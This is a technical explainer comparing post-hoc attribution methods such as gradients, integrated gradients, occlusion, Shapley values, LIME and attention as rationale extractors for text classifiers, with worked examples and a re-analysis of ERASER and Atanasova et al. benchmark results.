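# How Post-Hoc Attribution Methods Compare as Rationale Extractors for Text Classifiers

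## How word scores become a rationale and how the rationale is graded

A text classifier assigns a text one of a fixed set of labels. It might sort film reviews into positive and negative, flag toxic comments, or detect whether one sentence contradicts another. The classifiers in these studies are neural networks, mostly LSTMs, which process a text word by word, and transformers such as BERT. BERT is a language model that practitioners train further on labelled examples of their own task. Its basic version has 110 million learned weights, and nobody can tell by looking at them why the model labelled a particular review negative.

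A *rationale* is a subset of a text's tokens (words or pieces of words) offered as support for a classifier's decision. In some classifiers, one module picks a snippet as the rationale and a second module makes the prediction from that snippet alone. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets with human-marked rationales, treats these models as faithful by construction. For an ordinary classifier, a *post-hoc attribution method* scores each input token by its importance to the trained model's output, and the top-scored tokens serve as the rationale.

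Many such methods exist, and they can contradict one another. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, applied four of them to the same sentence and BERT sentiment classifier. The token "eastwood" had the highest score under one method, the lowest under two others and a middling score under the fourth. A developer who suspected that the model had tied certain names to a label could not have confirmed or ruled it out from these scores.

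Researchers compare the methods on two qualities. *Faithfulness* is how well an explanation reflects what the model used. *Human agreement*, which many papers call plausibility, is the overlap between a method's top tokens and the tokens people marked as evidence.

A classifier first turns each token $i$ of an $n$-token text into an embedding $x_i$, a vector of $d$ numbers. The network uses these vectors to compute a raw score $f_c$, called the logit, for each label $c$, then converts the logits into probabilities. A forward pass is one run from text to output. A backward pass works through the same calculation in reverse to find the derivatives of the output with respect to every input number. It takes about as much computation as one or two forward passes, so the number of passes roughly measures how much computation a method needs.

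### Gradients and their reduction

The simplest method uses the gradient $\nabla_{x_i} f_c(x_{1:n})$, the vector of derivatives of the label's score with respect to one token's embedding. It measures how fast the score would change if the embedding moved a little. One forward and one backward pass give the gradients for all tokens, however long the text is.

That leaves $d$ numbers per token (768 in BERT-base), but a ranking needs one. *Reduction* turns the vector into a single number. The L2 norm squares the components, adds them and takes the square root. The mean averages them. The dot product multiplies each component by the matching component of the embedding and adds up the results. For example, a token with the gradient $(3,-3)$ and the embedding $(1,-1)$ has an L2 norm of about 4.2, a mean of 0 and a dot product of 6. If the embedding were $(1,1)$, the dot product would also be 0.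 The same gradient can therefore put a token at the top of the ranking or give it a score of zero, so the choice of reduction can decide where a method ends up in a comparison. The L2 norm also discards the sign, so it cannot distinguish a word that raises the label's score from one that lowers it.

The dot-product version has a name of its own, input times gradient:

$$s_i=\nabla_{x_i} f_c(x_{1:n})\cdot x_i$$

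Gradient × input comes from linear models, where analysts multiply each coefficient by the value of its feature to see what the feature contributed. It takes as much compute as the plain gradient. Papers use the name loosely. Bastings and colleagues use it for the dot product of the gradient and the input. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) multiplies the two component by component, then takes the L2 norm or the mean of the result. The mean of $d$ products is their sum divided by $d$, so the mean version ranks tokens exactly as the dot product does. The L2 version is a different method, and its scores are unsigned.

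A gradient measures how the output responds to small changes in the input, so it can miss an input's effect when the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The function climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, even though raising $x$ from 0 to 2 has moved the output from 0 to 1. The same problem can occur when a classifier is already sure of its label.

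Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects gradients along a straight line from a baseline $b$, an input that stands for the absence of information, to the real text. In practice a sum over $m$ steps replaces the integral, and the score of a token is

$$s_i=(x_i-b_i)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{x_i} f_c\left(b+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-b)\right)$$

In the one-variable example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Taking the dot product over the embedding's components preserves completeness, but taking an L2 norm instead would not.

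The user has to choose both the baseline and the number of steps. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the all-zero embedding because training tends to leave unimportant words with small vectors, though they concede that no real text corresponds to it. Other users take the average embedding, or the embedding of the special token that the model reserves for masked, unknown or padding positions. Usually 20 to 300 steps were enough to bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though a translation model took 100 to 1,000. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass. If the scores don't add up to roughly the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline, the user has taken too few steps.

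### Methods that remove words

Other methods delete or mask words and record how the output changes, without using the network's internals. An invented model with a three-word vocabulary illustrates how these methods differ. It gives an empty text a probability of 0.50 for the label "positive". The probability rises by 0.40 if the text contains "superb", "moving" or both, and by 0.02 if it contains "film", so "superb moving film" gets 0.92.

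Occlusion replaces one token at a time with a baseline token and takes the drop in the output as the score:

$$s_i=f_c(x)-f_c(x\setminus i)$$

Occlusion needs $n+1$ forward passes for a text of $n$ words. Removing "superb" leaves the invented model's probability at 0.92 because "moving" is still in the text, so "superb" scores 0. "Moving" scores 0 for the same reason. Removing "film" lowers the probability to 0.90, so "film" scores 0.02. Occlusion ranks "film" first, although it is the least important word, because it never removes both adjectives together.

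The Shapley value, which game theorists devised for sharing out the winnings of a team, deals with such overlaps by adding the words one at a time in every possible order. In the version in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a word's score is its average effect at the moment it joins:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{r}\left[f(B_i^r\cup\{i\})-f(B_i^r)\right]$$

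Here $r$ runs over all orderings, and $B_i^r$ is the set of words that come before word $i$ in ordering $r$. Three words have six orderings. In three of them, "superb" comes before "moving" and adds 0.40. In the other three, "moving" comes first and adds the 0.40, so "superb" adds nothing. The average for "superb" is therefore 0.20. By symmetry, "moving" also scores 0.20, and "film" adds 0.02 in every ordering.

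The three scores sum to 0.42, exactly the difference between 0.50 and 0.92, whereas the occlusion scores sum to 0.02 and leave 0.40 unaccounted for. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) call this exact match local accuracy. They showed that Shapley values are the only additive scores that have local accuracy and meet two other conditions: an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score does not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

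Computing Shapley values exactly is infeasible for most texts because the number of word subsets doubles with each added word and passes one million at 20 words. Shapley value sampling instead averages over a fixed number of random word orderings, which takes about $n$ forward passes per ordering for a text of $n$ words.

Local accuracy and completeness are the same kind of guarantee, but different attributions can satisfy it. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$. Integrated gradients assign the whole change in output to $x_1$, the variable that limits it, while the Shapley value assigns half to each variable. They call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result to the other. That seems right, because the methods' results differ partly because they define importance differently, and no experiment will settle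 which definition to use.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single text. The procedure draws $N$ random subsets of the text's words and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a linear model $g$ to the results by minimising

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\bigl(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\bigr)$$

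where $z$ is a shortened text, $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros that records which words it contains, and $D$ is its distance from the full text (cosine distance, in the case of text). Shortened texts close to the original count for more, and the width $\sigma$ sets how much more. A cap on the number of words with non-zero coefficients keeps the explanation short. The coefficients are the scores, and the cost is $N$ forward passes. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples in a timing test; Bastings and colleagues tried 100, 1,000 and 3,000.

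The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIME does not guarantee local accuracy. If LIME's regression weights all eight subsets of the invented model's three words equally, it gives "superb" and "moving" 0.20 each and "film" 0.02, the same as their Shapley values. But the fitted base is 0.60, so the linear model predicts 1.02 for the full text, which is too high to be a probability. This happens because the invented model needs only one of "superb" and "moving", and a sum of separate word effects cannot reproduce that rule.

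KernelSHAP, the proposal of Lundberg and Lee, keeps LIME's regression and changes the weights. A subset with $|z'|$ of the $n$ words now has the weight

$$\pi(z')=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(n-|z'|)}$$

With these weights and no cap on the number of words, the coefficients are the Shapley values. The empty text and the full text have infinite weight, which forces the linear model to match the classifier's outputs for both (0.50 and 0.92 in the invented case). In a 20-word text, a subset of one or nineteen words has a weight of 0.05, and a subset of ten has a weight of about a millionth. Each sampled subset requires one forward pass, and Lundberg and Lee needed fewer passes than Shapley value sampling for similar accuracy.

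Atanasova and colleagues measured the computation each method took on BERT classifiers and found large differences. On e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with about 27 tokens each, LIME took roughly 4 times as much computation as a plain gradient, occlusion 12 times and Shapley value sampling 330 times. On film reviews, which average more than 800 tokens, the factors were about 760 for LIME, 120 for occlusion and 4,600 for Shapley value sampling.

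### Attention weights and methods that trace the signal

Attention weights cost nothing extra, because the network computes them anyway. In each layer of a transformer, several attention heads work side by side. Head $h$ computes a weight $\alpha_{ij}^h$ that sets how much position $i$ draws on position $j$, and the weights of any one position sum to 1. A typical score for token $j$ takes the position whose vector feeds the final classification step, call it position 0, and averages its weights on $j$ over the $H$ heads:

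$$s_j=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\alpha_{0j}^h$$

There are good reasons to doubt that attention weights measure importance. The weights apply to vectors that already contain information from neighbouring words, so a high weight on position $j$ need not mean that word $j$ mattered, as DeYoung and colleagues describe. Information also reaches the output by routes other than attention. Finally, the weights have no sign and are the same for every label.

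Two other methods trace contributions through the whole network. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output backwards by fixed rules. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) defines it so that the contributions in each layer sum to the logit, and *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) treats it as input times a modified gradient, which takes one backward pass to compute. In *DecompX*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023) work forwards. They split each token's vector into one part per input token and carry the parts through every layer and the classification head, which gives each token's signed contribution to each label.

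### The cut and the deletion scores

Scores become a rationale by a simple cut: sort the tokens and keep the top $k$. DeYoung and colleagues set $k$ to the average length of the human rationales in a dataset, or else try several lengths in turn. They then test the rationale by deleting words. Let $m(x)_c$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label $c$ for the text $x$, and let $r$ be the rationale. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in that probability after one removes the rationale:

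$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)_c-m(x\setminus r)_c$$

A large drop suggests that the model needed those words, so higher is better. *Sufficiency* is the drop when one keeps only the rationale:

$$\text{sufficiency}=m(x)_c-m(r)_c$$

A small drop suggests that the rationale was enough on its own, so lower is better. Both scores can be negative if the model becomes more confident on the shortened text. Here, *deletion scores* refers to these two scores and their variants.

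Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two methods differently. For "superb moving film", occlusion gave the words scores of 0, 0 and 0.02, and the Shapley value gave them 0.20, 0.20 and 0.02. At $k=1$ the occlusion rationale is "film". Removing it lowers the classifier's output from 0.92 to 0.90, a drop of 0.02, and keeping only "film" lowers it to 0.52, a drop of 0.40. The Shapley rationale is "superb", which ties with "moving" (either choice gives the same numbers). Removing it leaves the output at 0.92, and keeping only "superb" lowers it to 0.90, a drop of 0.02. Occlusion therefore has the better comprehensiveness, and the Shapley value has the better sufficiency.

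At $k=2$ occlusion adds one of its two zero-scored adjectives, say "superb", and the Shapley rationale becomes "superb moving". Both comparisons now come out the other way round:

| $k$ | Method | Rationale | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Probability with it alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Occlusion | film | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
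| 1 | Shapley | superb | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 2 | Occlusion | film, superb | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Shapley | superb, moving | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

Both methods compute their scores correctly. The comprehensiveness of a one-word rationale is the occlusion score of that word, so no method can beat occlusion on comprehensiveness at $k=1$, provided that the metric and occlusion remove words in the same way. The Shapley rationale does badly at $k=1$ because its single word has a perfect substitute, and it does well at $k=2$ because the substitute is removed too. Occlusion wins on sufficiency at $k=2$ almost by luck, because its rationale holds "film" and one adjective, which are enough for the model to output 0.92.

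Averaging over the two lengths gives the Shapley value 0.20 against 0.02 on comprehensiveness and 0.02 against 0.20 on sufficiency, a win on both. That is the case for not relying on a single $k$. DeYoung and colleagues average in a similar way and call the result *AOPC*, the area over the perturbation curve. For comprehensiveness it is

$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|\mathcal{B}|}\bigl[m(x)_c-m(x\setminus r_k)_c\bigr]$$

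and sufficiency has $m(r_k)_c$ in place of the last term. The set $\mathcal{B}$ has five bins, and $r_1$ to $r_5$ hold the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the tokens. The sum starts at $k=0$, an empty rationale, whose term is zero for comprehensiveness. Taken literally, the formula therefore gives five sixths of the plain average of the five drops, a detail that leaves the order of the methods alone but matters to anyone comparing numbers across papers.

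The number of tokens in each percentage bin depends on the length of the text. In ERASER, film reviews average 774 tokens, so their bins range from about 8 to 387 tokens. e-SNLI pairs average only 16 tokens, so the two smallest bins hold less than one token each and the result depends on how the software rounds.

Atanasova and colleagues use a variant in which they mask from 0 to 100% of the tokens in every test text, in steps of 10 percentage points and starting with the highest scores, and plot the classifier's performance on the task at each level. Their faithfulness score is the area under that curve. Lower is better, because performance drops early when the ranking is good.

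A drop of 0.10 may be large for one model and small for another, so studies also report a *random baseline*, the result when tokens are scored at random. A useful method has to beat this baseline. The baseline does not solve every problem, because texts with half their words missing are out-of-distribution, meaning they are unlike the texts the model was trained on.

### Agreement with people, and why it is a separate question

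Measures of human agreement compare the ranking with the tokens that annotators marked. One such measure, *average precision*, is based on the share of marked tokens among each marked token and all those ranked above it. The score is the average of these shares. If an annotator marked "superb" and "moving", the Shapley ranking scores 1 because both words are at the top. Occlusion ranks "film" first and the marked words second and third, so the shares are 1/2 and 2/3, and the score is 0.58. Atanasova and colleagues average this score over all texts in a dataset.

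The *area under the precision-recall curve* (AUPRC) is nearly the same quantity. The curve plots precision, the share of chosen tokens that people marked, against recall, the share of marked tokens that were chosen, as the cut-off moves through the whole ranking. Random scores give an AUPRC roughly equal to the proportion of marked tokens in the text, so raw values are hard to compare across datasets. In ERASER, the random baseline was 0.014 on full medical articles and 0.594 on short commonsense questions.

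*Token F1* needs a definite cut. It combines the precision $P$ and recall $R$ of the top $k$ tokens in one number:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

At $k=2$ the Shapley rationale scores 1 and the occlusion rationale 0.5.

*Cohen's kappa* usually measures how far the annotators agree with each other. It corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

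DeYoung and colleagues report agreement between annotators for six ERASER datasets, with kappa ranging from 0.62 to 0.85. People agree fairly well about which words count as evidence, but their annotations are not an exact standard.

None of this shows whether the model used the words. If the invented model's whole rise of 0.42 came from "film" rather than the adjectives, a faithful method would have to rank "film" first, and its average precision against the same annotator would be only 0.58. Real classifiers behave like this. Ribeiro and colleagues examined one that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME put "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the important words for one post. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were labeled "atheism". No annotator would mark that word as evidence of atheism,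 and an explanation that left it out to match annotators' choices would have hidden the fault.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers should keep an explanation's faithfulness strictly separate from how convincing it is. People can't judge faithfulness without already understanding the model, so their judgements measure only how convincing an explanation is. They consider the worst case to be an explanation that is convincing but wrong, such as one a judge relies on when a model predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Palikhe and colleagues raise the same worry about language models in medicine, finance and law.

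Explanations that help users make better decisions are not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights would help users spot the model's errors but reveal nothing about how it reached its predictions. They also say that tests of faithfulness should not use correct labels, because an explanation should work for wrong predictions too. By that rule, the masking curve of Atanasova and colleagues is not quite a pure measure of faithfulness, because it tracks task performance, which depends on the correct labels.

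Deletion scores don't rely on human judgement, but they assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption. "Superb" and "moving" violate it, which is why the two deletion scores gave opposite results. Any list of word scores simplifies a network that combines words, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail on some inputs. They see little use in further proofs that particular methods are unfaithful, and ask instead for measures of how faithful a method is on a given model, task or type of input.

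## Two benchmark studies from 2020 that ranked the methods differently

In the baseline results that DeYoung and colleagues presented with ERASER in 2020, LIME was more faithful than the gradient on six of seven datasets. That November, Atanasova and colleagues reported that gradients reduced by the L2 norm were more faithful than LIME on all three of their datasets and in all three kinds of network. Both studies used e-SNLI and film reviews, so different texts can't fully explain why the rankings differed.

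### The ERASER baselines

ERASER's seven datasets cover different tasks. In Evidence Inference, the model reads a full article about a clinical trial and decides whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome. BoolQ pairs yes/no questions with Wikipedia articles. In FEVER, the model judges whether a text supports or refutes a claim. In MultiRC, it judges whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is right. CoS-E consists of multiple-choice questions that require common sense. The other two datasets are the film reviews and e-SNLI.

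For five of the datasets, DeYoung and colleagues passed each text through BERT, ran an LSTM over BERT's output and used attention to combine the LSTM's states into one vector. They trained only the top two layers of BERT. The LSTM let them handle texts longer than BERT's limit of 512 tokens, because BERT could process a long text in pieces and the LSTM could read the outputs as one sequence. The texts in Evidence Inference and BoolQ, which average 4,761 and 3,583 tokens, were too long even for this, so for those datasets they replaced BERT with GloVe, a fixed table of word vectors. "Attention" in these results therefore means a single set of weights over LSTM states, and the results provide little evidence about the attention heads inside a transformer.

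They then scored tokens for each trained model using attention, a simple gradient, LIME and random values, averaging the random results over ten runs. The deletion scores are AOPC values, and bold marks the best result in each row.

| Measure | Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUPRC (higher is better) | Evidence Inference | **0.506** | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
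| | BoolQ | **0.525** | 0.072 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| | Film reviews | **0.417** | 0.385 | 0.280 | 0.259 |
| | FEVER | 0.235 | 0.232 | **0.291** | 0.244 |
| | MultiRC | **0.244** | 0.224 | 0.208 | 0.186 |
| | CoS-E | **0.606** | 0.585 | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| | e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.416 | **0.513** | 0.357 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Evidence Inference | -0.002 | **0.046** | 0.006 | -0.001 |
| | BoolQ | 0.010 | 0.024 | **0.028** | 0.000 |
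| | Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | **0.187** | 0.058 |
| | FEVER | 0.037 | 0.059 | **0.212** | 0.034 |
| | MultiRC | 0.036 | 0.077 | **0.213** | 0.029 |
| | CoS-E | 0.080 | 0.124 | **0.223** | 0.072 |
| | e-SNLI | 0.105 | 0.180 | **0.437** | 0.081 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | Evidence Inference | -0.023 | **-0.138** | -0.128 | -0.026 |
| | BoolQ | 0.022 | 0.031 | **-0.154** | 0.005 |
| | Film reviews | 0.097 | 0.112 | **0.093** | 0.330 |
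| | FEVER | 0.122 | 0.136 | **0.014** | 0.122 |
| | MultiRC | 0.052 | 0.064 | **-0.079** | 0.081 |
| | CoS-E | 0.217 | 0.226 | **0.143** | 0.224 |
| | e-SNLI | 0.583 | 0.472 | **0.389** | 0.487 |

LIME has the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency on every dataset except Evidence Inference, where the gradient is best on both. Some of the margins are large, as on e-SNLI, where removing LIME's top words lowers the predicted label's probability by 0.437 on average, compared with 0.180 for the gradient's top words. Others are too small to mean much. On film reviews, LIME's sufficiency is 0.093 and attention's is 0.097, with 200 reviews in the test set and no error bars.

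I would also put little weight on the two GloVe datasets.

The classifiers there had a macro F1 (the F1 for each label, averaged over the labels) of only 0.429 and 0.471. On a yes/no task, 0.471 is no better than guessing. An attribution method has little to find in a model that has learned so little, and removing any method's top words lowers the probability by at most 0.046.

LIME is the only method that beats random scores on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency in all seven datasets. The gradient always has better comprehensiveness than random scores, but worse sufficiency on BoolQ, FEVER and CoS-E. On e-SNLI, attention's top words support the prediction less well than randomly chosen words (sufficiency of 0.583 against 0.487, where lower is better).

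Random scores also beat some methods on human agreement, measured by AUPRC. They score higher than attention and the gradient on FEVER, and higher than the gradient and LIME on CoS-E. On CoS-E, LIME has the worst human agreement of the four columns but the best result on both deletion scores.

DeYoung and colleagues concluded that LIME does particularly well on faithfulness. Attention had the best AUPRC on five datasets, though its lead on two of them looks doubtful. Its comprehensiveness was poor, and they took this combination as a sign that its explanations are plausible but not faithful.

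### Attention's AUPRC on the long documents

On Evidence Inference, attention has an AUPRC of 0.506, and every other column is at 0.016 or below. If that score is correct, a weak classifier that never saw a human rationale learned to find a few dozen relevant words among almost 5,000. DeYoung and colleagues also trained extractors on the human rationales, and the best reached a token F1 of 0.468 on Evidence Inference and 0.134 on BoolQ. Token F1 and AUPRC are different measures, but it would still be strange for attention to reach an AUPRC of 0.525 on BoolQ without that training.

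A likelier explanation is that many attention weights were tied. This is an inference from the published numbers, and DeYoung and colleagues do not discuss it. Suppose every token in a text has the same score. Then only one cut is possible, the one that selects all the tokens. Its recall is 1 and its precision is $p$, the share of tokens that people marked. If the software adds a starting point with recall 0 and precision 1 and draws a straight line between the two, the area under the line is

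$$\text{AUPRC}_{\text{tied}}=\frac{1+p}{2}$$

People marked 1.34% of the tokens in the Evidence Inference training texts, which gives 0.507, compared with a reported 0.506. For BoolQ, they marked 6.64% in the training texts and 7.13% in the validation texts, which gives 0.533 to 0.536, compared with a reported 0.525. The BoolQ match is looser, but a marked share of 5% in the test texts would give exactly 0.525.

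Common software works this way. In Python, scikit-learn's *precision_recall_curve* function always adds the point with precision 1 and recall 0. ferret, a later library that implements ERASER's measures, takes that function's output and joins the points with straight lines. ERASER's numbers would show the same effect if its code used the same two steps. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, identified both the fixed starting point and the straight line across ties as sources of inflated results. In one of their examples, ten tools gave six different values for the same classifier, from 0.416 to 0.684.

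Attention's deletion scores also fit this explanation. On Evidence Inference they are -0.002 and -0.023, almost the same as the random scores' -0.001 and -0.026, as expected if the order of the tokens carried no information. The random scores rarely tie, so they are not inflated this way.

Without these two datasets, attention has the best human agreement on three of the remaining five. On one of these, CoS-E, its lead over random scores is only 0.012, so film reviews and MultiRC are the only clear cases left.

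### Five properties in place of two

Atanasova and colleagues compared six methods: the plain gradient, input times gradient, guided backpropagation, occlusion, Shapley value sampling and LIME. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that lets only non-negative values flow back through the network's ReLU functions. The study reduced the output of each of the three gradient methods by both the L2 norm and the mean, giving nine sets of scores in total. It left out attention, and neither study tested integrated gradients.

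The datasets were e-SNLI, the film reviews and a set of tweets labelled by sentiment, in which annotators had marked the words that expressed the sentiment. For each dataset, the researchers trained three kinds of network from five random seeds: BERT, an LSTM, and a CNN, which looks for patterns in short windows of neighbouring words. BERT had the highest macro F1 on every dataset, at 0.892 on e-SNLI, 0.856 on film reviews and 0.781 on tweets. The LSTM reached only 0.567 on film reviews.

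"A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification" measured agreement with human rationales by mean average precision, using the attribution scores for the correct label. If all scores tie, average precision equals $p$, the fraction of tokens in the human rationale, so ties cannot inflate it as they can inflate an AUPRC computed with linear interpolation. On e-SNLI with BERT, input times gradient reached 0.624 when the values for each token's embedding dimensions were combined by L2 norm and 0.356 when they were averaged, while LIME reached 0.465 and random scores 0.297.

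On untrained networks, whose weights were still random, the same measurement gave BERT 0.254 instead of 0.624. For the LSTM, the plain gradient's agreement was 0.502 after training and 0.410 before it, and on film reviews it was 0.108 and 0.106. Much of the LSTM's apparent agreement with people therefore did not come from training.

The second property, faithfulness, is measured by the area under the masking curve, where lower is better. The third, *confidence indication*, is how well the scores predict the model's confidence. When the model is sure of a label, the words should have high scores for that label and low scores for the others. Atanasova and colleagues used the differences in scores between labels to predict the model's confidence with a logistic regression, and reported the average error. Because BERT is nearly always confident, they repeated the test with extra copies of the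 low-confidence texts, so that always predicting the average confidence would not produce a low error. In this version, on e-SNLI with BERT, Shapley value sampling had an error of 0.158, the L2 gradients about 0.26 and random scores 0.276.

Keeping the sign helps here. With the CNN on e-SNLI, input times gradient had an error of 0.153 with the mean, which keeps the sign, and 0.225 with the L2 norm, which discards it. The L2 norm did better on human agreement.

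The last two properties are *rationale consistency* and *dataset consistency*. For rationale consistency, they gave the same text to two networks of the same kind and measured the distance between the networks' internal activations and the distance between the two explanations. They then computed Spearman's $\rho$, a rank correlation that runs from -1 to 1, between these distances over many pairs of networks, including untrained ones. A high value means that networks that process a text similarly also get similar explanations. Dataset consistency is the same calculation for two texts in one network, over 2,000 pairs with high word overlap and 2,000 random pairs.

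Rationale consistency and dataset consistency are less direct than the other measures, and their results are erratic. On e-SNLI with BERT, LIME had the highest rationale consistency at 0.519, while input times gradient had 0.311 with the L2 norm and -0.102 with the mean. But random scores reached 0.426 with the CNN on film reviews, where they should have been near zero. Dataset consistency for the plain gradient on e-SNLI with BERT was 0.378 with the mean and 0.027 with the L2 norm, even though the two versions scored almost the same on human agreement and faithfulness.

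### The average that put gradients first

The main comparison rescales all five properties to run from 0 to 1 and averages them. Faithfulness makes up only a fifth of that average, so the result is not a faithfulness ranking. The table leaves out the mean versions of the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, neither of which came first anywhere.

| Network and dataset | Gradient, L2 | Input × gradient, L2 | Input × gradient, mean | Guided, L2 | LIME | Shapley sampling | Occlusion | Random |
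|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, e-SNLI | 0.781 | 0.796 | 0.364 | 0.782 | **0.809** | 0.479 | 0.523 | 0.201 |
| BERT, film reviews | **0.687** | 0.676 | 0.432 | 0.676 | 0.604 | 0.481 | 0.323 | 0.517 |
| BERT, tweets | 0.696 | **0.754** | 0.307 | 0.685 | 0.553 | 0.667 | 0.556 | 0.185 |
| CNN, e-SNLI | 0.875 | **0.881** | 0.576 | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.460 | 0.554 | 0.209 |
| CNN, film reviews | **0.796** | 0.759 | 0.662 | 0.788 | 0.572 | 0.648 | 0.411 | 0.468 |
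| CNN, tweets | 0.631 | 0.636 | 0.613 | 0.628 | **0.681** | 0.630 | 0.594 | 0.384 |
| LSTM, e-SNLI | 0.800 | **0.820** | 0.432 | 0.805 | 0.759 | 0.606 | 0.609 | 0.166 |
| LSTM, film reviews | 0.583 | **0.685** | 0.481 | 0.660 | 0.233 | 0.605 | 0.589 | 0.343 |
| LSTM, tweets | 0.704 | 0.693 | 0.441 | **0.720** | 0.630 | 0.526 | 0.681 | 0.225 |

Atanasova and colleagues conclude that gradient-based explanations are the best for all three models and all three tasks. This holds for averages, since an L2 gradient method comes first for every network when averaged over the datasets, and for every dataset when averaged over the networks. Among the nine individual combinations, LIME comes first in two, BERT on e-SNLI and the CNN on tweets. These individual results fit the paper's more cautious wording, that a gradient method is always first or second.

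Faithfulness did not contribute to either of LIME's two wins. With the CNN on tweets, LIME's masking curve has an area of 65.78, the worst of all nine sets of scores, which means its top words mattered least to the classifier's performance. The areas for the L2 gradients are all below 36. LIME still has the best average there, largely because its rationale consistency is 0.730, the highest of any method. A developer who chose a method for that classifier by average score would therefore choose the least faithful one by the masking measure.

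Another weakness of the average is that random scores can beat some attribution methods. With BERT on film reviews, the score in the random column is 0.517, higher than the scores for occlusion, Shapley value sampling or the mean version of input times gradient.

### Faithfulness on its own

The faithfulness results alone are more one-sided than the average. Lower is better here.

| Network and dataset | Gradient, L2 | Input × gradient, L2 | Input × gradient, mean | LIME | Shapley sampling | Occlusion |
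|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, e-SNLI | 38.01 | **37.05** | 56.98 | 48.14 | 56.05 | 55.24 |
| BERT, film reviews | **49.05** | 50.22 | 64.47 | 59.04 | 65.84 | 69.00 |
| BERT, tweets | 39.29 | **37.04** | 55.52 | 42.17 | 52.99 | 52.23 |
| CNN, e-SNLI | 34.16 | **31.55** | 47.06 | 56.16 | 51.78 | 54.32 |
| CNN, film reviews | **49.04** | 49.20 | 62.05 | 59.09 | 59.69 | 59.86 |
| CNN, tweets | **35.67** | 35.86 | 64.45 | 65.78 | 64.72 | 61.17 |
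| LSTM, e-SNLI | 38.26 | **37.95** | 49.52 | 51.93 | 51.05 | 54.73 |
| LSTM, film reviews | 36.22 | **36.03** | 43.57 | 44.41 | 44.05 | 45.01 |
| LSTM, tweets | 37.23 | **36.75** | 48.71 | 54.95 | 53.97 | 48.68 |

Both L2 gradients beat LIME in all nine rows. The numbers only make sense as areas under the performance curve, where lower is better. The formula in Atanasova and colleagues' paper instead subtracts the masked performance from the original performance, which would make higher areas better and reverse the ranking. But the LSTM on film reviews starts at an F1 of 0.567 and should end near 0.333, the F1 of a model that gives every review the same label, so its drop could hardly average 36 to 46 points.

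The reduction matters more in this table than the choice between gradients and word removal. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the mean does badly because averaging hundreds of values smooths out the differences between tokens. The plain gradient is a counterexample, scoring 37.98 with the mean and 38.01 with the L2 norm on e-SNLI with BERT. Guided backpropagation also scores 38.01 with the L2 norm, but 53.43 with the mean. The simplest explanation is that their software dropped the minus signs from the plain gradient before averaging but kept them for the other two methods, so positive and negative values could cancel only in those two. This is an inference, since the paper does not describe this step.

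If it is right, then in all nine combinations every set of unsigned scores (the plain gradient in both versions and the other two gradient methods with the L2 norm) is more faithful than every set of signed scores, whether the signed scores come from gradients, LIME, occlusion or Shapley value sampling.

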